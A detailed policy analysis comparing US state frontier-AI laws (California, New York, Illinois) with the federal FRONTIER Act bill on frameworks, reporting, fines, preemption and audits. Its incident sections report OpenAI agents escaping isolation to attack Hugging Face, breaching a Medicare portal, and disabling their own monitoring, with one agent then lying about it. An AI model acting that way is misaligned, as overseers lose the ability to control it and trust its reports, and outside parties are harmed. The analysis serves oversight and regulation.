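Like California, New York and Illinois regulate model developers, not owners of computing hardware, though only California's law is in force so far. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the replacement brought the law closer to California's. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

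The FRONTIER Act bill would replace the state laws with a federal law. It uses most of the same terms but draws the line between large and small developers differently.

### Who is a frontier developer

Under all four texts, a frontier developer is roughly anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. This includes nonprofit developers, which the 2023 order did not cover. However, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the amended act, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

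A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. BIS's 2024 draft had no such conditions and covered any training run above the threshold. The difference could matter for automated AI research, because a company that trained a very large model only to design and test other AI systems could argue that the model was not meant for general output. That argument would be weak for an ordinary language model that the company used for research.

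California and New York cover a person who "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The Illinois law and the federal bill leave out those words. In California, a developer that starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 90 days, is a frontier developer on the first day. In Illinois, it could claim that no frontier model exists until about day 30, when the run passes 10^26 operations. A court would probably reject this claim because the Illinois definition includes anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, but California's wording is clearer.

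New York's law also depends on location, applying only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It might not cover a developer whose staff and computers are elsewhere and who has no outside users. California's law has no similar clause, though a court would presumably want some connection to the state. The federal bill covers models that someone makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce", the usual basis for federal regulation of business. A developer that kept its model in-house could argue that the model was not in commerce, but courts read the phrase broadly, and other parts of the bill deal expressly with internal use.

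California's law also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer working for the military could therefore lawfully leave out some of what the state would otherwise require.

### Who is a large one

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. Only a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and send officials summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. In New York and Illinois, only large developers must register. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that these companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require another law.

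All three states classify a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a company can raise billions of dollars and spend them on training without being classified as large.

The federal bill would cover developers that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization.

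The following invented developers have the same revenue every year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | State laws | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with rich backers and few customers | $30 million | $4 billion | Not large | Large |
| Lab that sells nothing | None | $4 billion | Not large | Not large |
| Software company with one frontier model | $2 billion | $300 million | Large | Not large |
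| Leading AI company | $10 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large |

The federal approach has the advantage of covering the start-up, which earns $90 million in three years. That is enough to fall under the bill but far too little to fall under the state laws. The bill is also easier on the software company, which has high sales but does little AI development.

Neither approach covers a lab that sells nothing, and an organization that wanted to develop AI quietly might keep its models for itself and have no customers. The bill would cover such an organization if $1 billion in spending were enough without any revenue. The revenue condition seems to add little at that level of spending, because nearly all organizations that spend $1 billion on AI development can afford to write a safety framework.

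The rule on affiliates narrows this gap in some cases. Under the state laws, affiliates include any company under common control with the developer, but not an investor without control. If one billionaire controls both the lab and a carmaker with $10 billion in sales, the lab counts as large. The bill's definition seems to contain a drafting error, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns the lab directly.

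### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish on its website and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model causes it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

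The developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. California and New York require the developer to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Illinois has the same rules, but its framework duty does not begin until January 1, 2028.

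The state laws make it a violation for a developer to break its own framework, but they set no minimum standard for what the framework must promise. This rewards vague writing, because a company that makes precise commitments takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". New York slightly offsets this incentive by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail".

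The federal bill is stronger on frameworks because it would require the Under Secretary for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for them within 180 days and review those requirements every year. However, its list of topics is a little shorter than the states' because it requires developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally but omits the separate topic of managing catastrophic risk from internal use.

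A framework describes methods and does not list models, so a company could train five new models without changing the framework it publishes. The company can redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the redaction, gives a reason and keeps the full text for five years. The bill would also require it to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

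### The transparency report

Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their frameworks. A company that already publishes a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, can put this information there.

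The report does not have to give the compute used, the training dates or the training data. A reader can infer from it that the developer regards the model as a frontier model, but not whether training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations or 10^27.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A developer can therefore use a model throughout its own organization and give outside testers access to it without publishing anything.

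The bill keeps this trigger, with some changes. It would require the risk assessments from every frontier developer, but only those done under a safety framework, which smaller developers would not need to have. A developer could postpone publication when it supplied a model to a customer under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by deployment. The government would therefore learn of some models that the public did not know existed, but only if they were supplied to a customer.

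The state laws and the bill also treat false statements differently. The state laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. This applies to any such statement, so a false assurance to a newspaper could be a violation. The bill's general prohibition covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are false. The states would therefore have a better case than the federal government against a company that publicly and falsely denied that an unreleased model was dangerous.

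### Registration

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer files the statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the office's costs. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes nearly the same requirement from the same day, but developers there file with the state's emergency management agency. California does not require developers to register.

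The bill would create a similar prohibition nationwide, starting one year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Because the prohibition applies to developing a model, a large developer would have to file before it began training. Of these texts, the bill comes closest to imposing a federal duty before a training run.

The statement describes the company and does not list its models, training runs or data centers. It gives the developer's names, offices, significant owners and three people whom officials can contact. The developer renews it every year under the bill and in Illinois, and every two years in New York, or earlier if ownership of a frontier model or the information in the statement changes. Starting another training run does not require an early renewal.

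The bill would have the Under Secretary publish a list of the developers that have filed, and the engrossed text of the Illinois law, an earlier version, also provided for one. Such a list could reveal that an organization has become a frontier developer, but it would not show how many models the organization trained or how large they were.

### No notice of a training run

Neither the three state laws nor the federal bill requires a developer to tell anyone that a training run has begun or finished.

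Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has published its framework and registered in New York and Illinois. In February 2027 it starts a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which finishes in June. It then uses the model to write code and run AI experiments, and never releases it. Its framework already applies to all its frontier models and its disclosure statements are still accurate, so neither needs to change. The company does not have to publish a transparency report, because no third party has received the model. The only routine document that might mention the model is the company's confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

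Under the 2024 proposed rule, the company would have listed the run in its January 15, 2027 notice if it had planned the run by then. The state laws require more information about a company's safety practices than BIS asked for, and much less about what the company is building.

New York could, without a new statute, ask developers to list their current and planned runs above the threshold. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Wiley Rein notes that the office can write rules for additional reporting to facilitate safety and transparency. A developer might object that the legislature intended a narrower disclosure, since the items it listed all concern the company's identity and ownership, but the wording favors the office.

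### Fines and who can seek them

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation |
| Fine for a missing disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day in the engrossed text | $10,000 a day |
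| Developers subject to the ordinary fine | Large only | Large only | Large only | All frontier developers |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

The third row shows a weakness in the state laws. A smaller frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the ordinary fines apply only to large developers. The start-up in the earlier example, with $4 billion to spend and $30 million in sales, could ignore these duties without risking such a fine.

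The fines are also small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register comes to $365,000 a year, and its office can impose it only after notice and a hearing. Under the bill, a company that trained a model for 40 days without a disclosure statement would owe $400,000, less than 1% of Heim and Koessler's cost estimate for a run at the threshold. The bill's general fine of up to $1 million a day might also apply, since the registration duty is in the same section, but a court could decide that the specific penalty replaces it.

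The daily fines first appeared in an earlier federal draft. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the policy organization Future of Privacy Forum, suggested that they might be less strict than the states' fines, because the state laws do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But the federal fines seem more likely to be the stricter ones when a developer fails to publish a required document. If a developer went 100 days without publishing a framework, the bill would allow fines of up to $100 million, while a California court might well count a single violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

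The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. Anyone who disobeyed would face the bill's heaviest penalties, including fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful disobedience would be a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. These orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They could cover models that a developer never releases, but the secretary would first have to know that such a model existed.

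### California's first year

Only California's duties applied during 2026, so any record of compliance comes from there. Part of that record is public, so anyone can check online whether a large developer has published a framework and whether it released a transparency report with a new model. The California Legislature noted in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. SB 53's main change for those companies was that breaking their own published commitments became unlawful.

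Outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether a company keeps those commitments. A researcher might notice that a company's transparency report omits a test the company promised in its framework. The researcher can complain publicly or write to the attorney general, but only the attorney general can sue. The New York and Illinois laws likewise rule out private lawsuits. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company accused of a breach can also dispute what the wording meant.

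Starting January 1, 2027, the California law requires two annual reports, one from the Office of Emergency Services on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed and one from the attorney general on disclosures by employees. Both reports must be anonymous and aggregated, so they will not name the developers involved. The law does not require either office to count missing frameworks, late transparency reports or investigations, so there may be no official account of which companies obeyed it.

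### From the June draft to the bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of that proposal on June 4, 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and also covered subjects such as workforce training and mass layoffs.

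The draft's rules on dangerous models followed the state laws fairly closely. It called for published frameworks, transparency reports and confidential reports on catastrophic risks from a large developer's own use of its models. The reports would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could also have volunteered their models for a federal testing program. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft omitted the registration duty in the New York and Illinois laws, and that it defined frontier developers to exclude any with $50 million or less in revenue. A wealthy laboratory without customers would therefore have owed no reports, even about an accident.

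The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 corrected both points by adding registration and moving the $50 million test to the definition of a large developer. A laboratory without revenue would therefore at least have to report critical safety incidents. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill.

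The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan showed no further action as of early September. In December 2026 the sponsors have little time left, because the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The next Congress would then need a new bill.

### The dispute over state law

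The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. It would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

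The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and that the bill would give developers clear rules. Another reasonable argument for national rules is that a model released in California is usually available everywhere, so a few state legislatures end up setting rules for the whole country.

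Supporters of state action stress accountability. One defender of the Illinois law, quoted in the Daily Herald, said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" avoid accountability and leave ordinary people to bear the costs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

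The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is not very persuasive at the moment for published documents. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording, and one framework and one transparency report should satisfy all three. The laws differ mainly in details such as the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California and New York let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and Illinois would accept an equivalent federal law in place of its whole act if that law included audits. The sponsors' argument would be stronger if a dozen more states passed laws with different definitions.

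The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether the override covers existing state laws. The word "new" might leave the obligations in those laws in place, but the ban on enforcing state laws and the sponsors' aim of uniform rules suggest otherwise. If the override does cover existing laws, it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, neither California nor the federal government could penalize a company for having no framework.

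The override would also limit states' ability to fill the gap in reporting on training runs. It covers disclosures about the "training" of a model if they relate to assessing or monitoring catastrophic risk. States therefore probably could not require notice of large training runs for that purpose, even though the bill itself requires no such notice. They might still be able to collect reports from data center owners that neither build nor own AI models, but several of the largest owners build or own them.

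## Reports on internal use and safety incidents

A developer that never releases a frontier model does not have to publish a transparency report about it. State officials could still learn about the model from the confidential summaries that large developers send them on the risks of internal use, or from a report of a critical safety incident.

### California's summaries

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that assesses the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or give the office a way to reject a schedule. A developer could send one summary a year, and the attorney general would have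 to sue to establish that this was not often enough.

The law also doesn't list what a summary must contain. The developer need not name its models, give their training compute or describe what its employees use them for. Suppose a company finishes training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in June 2027 and uses it for AI research without releasing it. Its next summary might identify the model and explain how the company tested it, or it might say in two sentences that the company assessed internal use under its framework and found the catastrophic risk to be low. The short version would probably comply if it was accurate. If the company knew of a serious danger, sending that version would violate the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

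The reporting duty covers only assessments that the developer has made. SB 53 does not directly require an assessment of every model in internal use; that obligation comes from the developer's own safety framework. If the framework promises assessments only for models that score above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer has nothing to summarize for a model that scores lower.

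The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. These protections should make it easier for companies to be frank. However, the law requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. It also lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention the summaries. If a summary revealed that a company's AI was rapidly designing better AI, the office would have no express authority under SB 53 to tell the federal government.

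### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A summary only has to address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as it does for safety frameworks. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a developer's AI agents broke into 80 companies in unrelated incidents and did $20 million of damage at each, the harm would not meet the threshold, even though it totaled $1.6 billion. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form without a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that supplies the military can therefore leave out the risks of the military's lawful use.

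The FRONTIER Act bill has a slightly wider definition than the states do. It adds cyber weapons to their list and counts any assistance that is not publicly available, rather than only expert-level assistance.

None of these definitions mentions automated AI research. A developer would have to cover it only if the developer thought the research could lead to one of the listed harms, most plausibly by producing a model that escapes control. Two companies doing the same work could honestly disagree about that. A company that doubled the speed of its research every few months, and believed its models were safe, could send four accurate summaries a year without mentioning the speedup. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, includes the full automation of AI research among the challenges that California still has to address.

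### The other states and the bill

New York, Illinois and the federal bill set the same three-month default, but they give officials more control over exceptions. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, lets a developer use a different schedule only if the state office agrees. The Illinois General Assembly appears to require the same, though the provision is awkwardly worded. In Illinois, the duty to submit summaries also starts a year before the framework duty, so during 2027 the state will receive summaries of assessments that its law does not yet require developers to plan.

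| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Schedule other than every three months | Developer's choice, if reasonable | Needs the office's agreement | Appears to need the agency's agreement | Needs the Under Secretary's agreement |
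| Duty of officials to review the summaries | None | None | None | Yes |
| Express power to share summaries with other governments or agencies | None | Yes | None | Yes, with state attorneys general who opt in |

The bill's wording is also a little stronger, since it would require "a summary of an assessment" every three months, while the state laws refer to "any assessment". The natural reading is that a large developer would have to do an assessment to have one to summarize. The outside assessors that the bill requires for very large developers would also have to examine internal use.

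Neither the bill nor any of the state laws requires a developer to list the models it uses internally. Officials who wanted such a list would have to ask for it, and a developer could refuse unless the officials had some other power to demand it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. The US House of Representatives bill uses the same four categories but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them.

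| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit it | Same as the states |

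The injury requirement makes the rule on stolen weights very weak. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly, the developer would have nothing to report. If someone were hurt with the model's help two years later, the developer would probably never learn of the connection. California's separate rules protecting employees who report dangers use a broader definition that includes thefts causing property loss, but it does not determine what the company must report.

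Reports in the category for harm from a catastrophic risk are unlikely to provide early warning. Officials will already know about a disaster that has killed dozens of people or destroyed a billion dollars of property, though they may not know that an AI model contributed to it.

Deception is the only category in the state laws that can require a report before anyone suffers harm. A developer must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This category is the most relevant to an organization that uses its AI systems to improve themselves, because models that do research inside a company may have access to its code and monitoring tools. But the developer decides whether the increase in risk was material,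 and has no duty to report an episode it regards as a harmless malfunction.

A company has to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage reports about other foundation models but do not require them. Members of the public can also submit reports in all three states, and officials may review them but do not have to.

### How quickly developers must report

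California gives a frontier developer 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Illinois and the bill also set a 72-hour deadline and use the reasonable-belief test. Illinois requires developers to report to both the state attorney general and the emergency management agency.

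When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer notices something odd on March 1, the company has good reason by March 3 to believe that a model has deceived its monitors, and it confirms this on March 20. The New York and Illinois reports would be due on March 6. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 20 and had until April 4 to report it.

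The laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the state laws, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. The bill requires a report to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction.

Read literally, the states' 24-hour rule has a serious gap because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights does not become one until somebody has been hurt. A developer that learned on Monday that terrorists had stolen its model and planned to use it on Friday might have no duty under these provisions to call the police. The bill would avoid this because any theft of weights would count immediately. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but a law meant for emergencies should not rely on them to do so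 voluntarily.

The state reporting forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The answer to the last item could be the first sign to officials that an unreleased model exists.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's AI agents acted against its wishes in several incidents in 2026. Agents are software systems that use AI models and tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction. Three of these incidents show how the definitions apply in practice.

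California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days in July, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), so officials and the public knew of it by then at the latest. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

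*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That seems right for three of the categories. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents, but the known harm was to data rather than people.

It is less clear whether the incident involved deception. OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. If the agents also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors, the incident would qualify only if the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The law names cyberattacks without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, so there was a reasonable argument for requiring a report. OpenAI could have replied that the attack arose in a cybersecurity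 evaluation, but the law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, not tests of hacking skill.

If the incident had qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 21, the California deadline would have been August 5. OpenAI announced it publicly well before then. A duty to report would have mattered more for the Medicare breach in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Australian officials therefore could not act or inform the public for at least two months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

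The Medicare breach, with only minor direct effects, would not have met the state definitions of a reportable incident unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way. Even if the breach had been reportable, Australia would not have received a prompt warning, because ordinary incident reports go to officials in the relevant American state. Under the federal bill, they would go to the Commerce Department.

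The cases of weakened monitoring come closest to the states' deception category. Boone reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates OpenAI's description of two such cases to October 20. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

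These agents were working inside the company, so the exception for tests probably does not apply, and they did subvert monitoring. But the agent that lied seems to have done so afterward, so a lawyer could argue that it did not use deception to weaken the monitoring. That distinction matters little if the lie would have kept the monitoring weak for longer. OpenAI's stronger argument would be that the cases did not show materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge because OpenAI is uncertain about the cause. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

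| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | State definition | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | July 21, from OpenAI's announcement | Not met, according to California | Probably met, as loss of control |
| Medicare portal breach | June 2026 | September, when the Australian government learned of it | Apparently not met | Probably met, as loss of control |
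| Weakened monitoring | Shortly before its disclosure in October 2026 | October, from OpenAI | Arguable | Probably met, as loss of control |

The last column assumes that the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company might argue that an agent misreading an instruction is a mistake rather than a loss of control.

### California's suit against OpenAI

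On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the suit's main allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report them to the state only if someone had died or been injured, or if the deception category applied. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, so the state apparently learned the total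 through the investigation, not through incident reports.

Xinhua describes the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither requires Bonta to show that an incident met SB 53's definition. He could in principle also cite violations of SB 53 as "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other laws.

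These older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay restitution, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted the people OpenAI misled instead.

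OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. If he is right about the other labs, they probably have incidents that no law requires them to report.

Alabama acted before California, although it has no law like SB 53. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over Hugging Face. A subpoena can produce more information than an incident report, but only after an attorney general has heard about an incident.

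### Proposals for a wider definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

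An earlier text of New York's act, also published by the New York State Senate, had a wider definition of a safety incident. It covered a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face attack would very likely have qualified, since the agents went beyond their task and OpenAI's isolation controls failed. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

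The bill's approach of dropping the injury requirement is better than a narrow definition, even if "loss of control" needs defining. A narrow definition would spare officials many reports of minor faults, but at present numbers they could handle the volume. If five developers each reported 80 incidents in a year, officials would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small office could read. The number will probably rise as companies run more agents, and Ziosi lists the triage of incident reports among the choices California must make early. But officials can sort a large number of reports by severity, whereas a narrow definition would leave them unable to act on incidents that go unreported.

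### What the public will see

The public will not see the summaries or the incident reports themselves. Starting January 1, 2027, California's anonymized annual reports on incidents will go to the Legislature and the governor. New York's reports begin on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. The bill would require the first federal report by January 1, 2028.

All of these reports must leave out information that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description could reveal which company was involved, so officials may feel they have to remove a lot. For example, a reader might learn that there were five incidents but not whether they happened at five companies or one.

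California's report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, and developers had to report only those that met the definition of a critical safety incident. The report could therefore list none for 2026, a year in which OpenAI alone acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times. It also does not have to describe what the office learned from the summaries of internal-use risk. The New York and Illinois reports must include other information that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, which would let officials describe trends in internal use without naming a company.

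## How a false or missing report could be found

Every duty in the state laws and the federal bill relies on developers to report on themselves. Officials can compare a false report with other evidence, but if a developer files nothing, they need some independent reason to suspect that a report is missing. California apparently learned only after opening an investigation that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

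### Independent audits

Of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois requires audits. New York's original RAISE Act required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report, but the amended act dropped this duty, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The FRONTIER Act bill would add a yearly compliance audit and a second, more demanding review for the biggest companies.

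| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act verification organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Large | Large | Very large |
| Earliest start | January 1, 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first suitable license |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Main question | Did the developer obey the state's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
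| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |

In Illinois, the auditor may see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes or making copies. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

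The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the Illinois General Assembly let developers redact that version too. A company could therefore redact a passage about an unreleased model as a trade secret. Under the federal bill, Commerce would probably get the full text, because developers would have to send it an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

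Under the Illinois act, an auditor does not have to confirm that a company reported each critical safety incident, because the duty to report is in a different section from the one the auditor checks. The auditor might still look at how the company handles incidents, since its framework must cover that.

Neither the Illinois law nor the bill requires auditors to look for models or training runs that a developer has left out. If a company with four frontier models gives its auditor a list of three, the auditor could compare those three with the framework, find nothing wrong and sign a clean report. To find the fourth, the auditor would have to start with records that the company did not prepare for the audit, such as logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and ask what each large job was for.

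An Illinois auditor could reasonably demand those logs, because the framework has to apply to all of a developer's frontier models and checking that requires a complete list of them. But the developer could argue that the logs are not "reasonably necessary", or supply an edited copy. The bill would give an auditor access to staff and systems, so the auditor could question the engineers and look at the job records directly.

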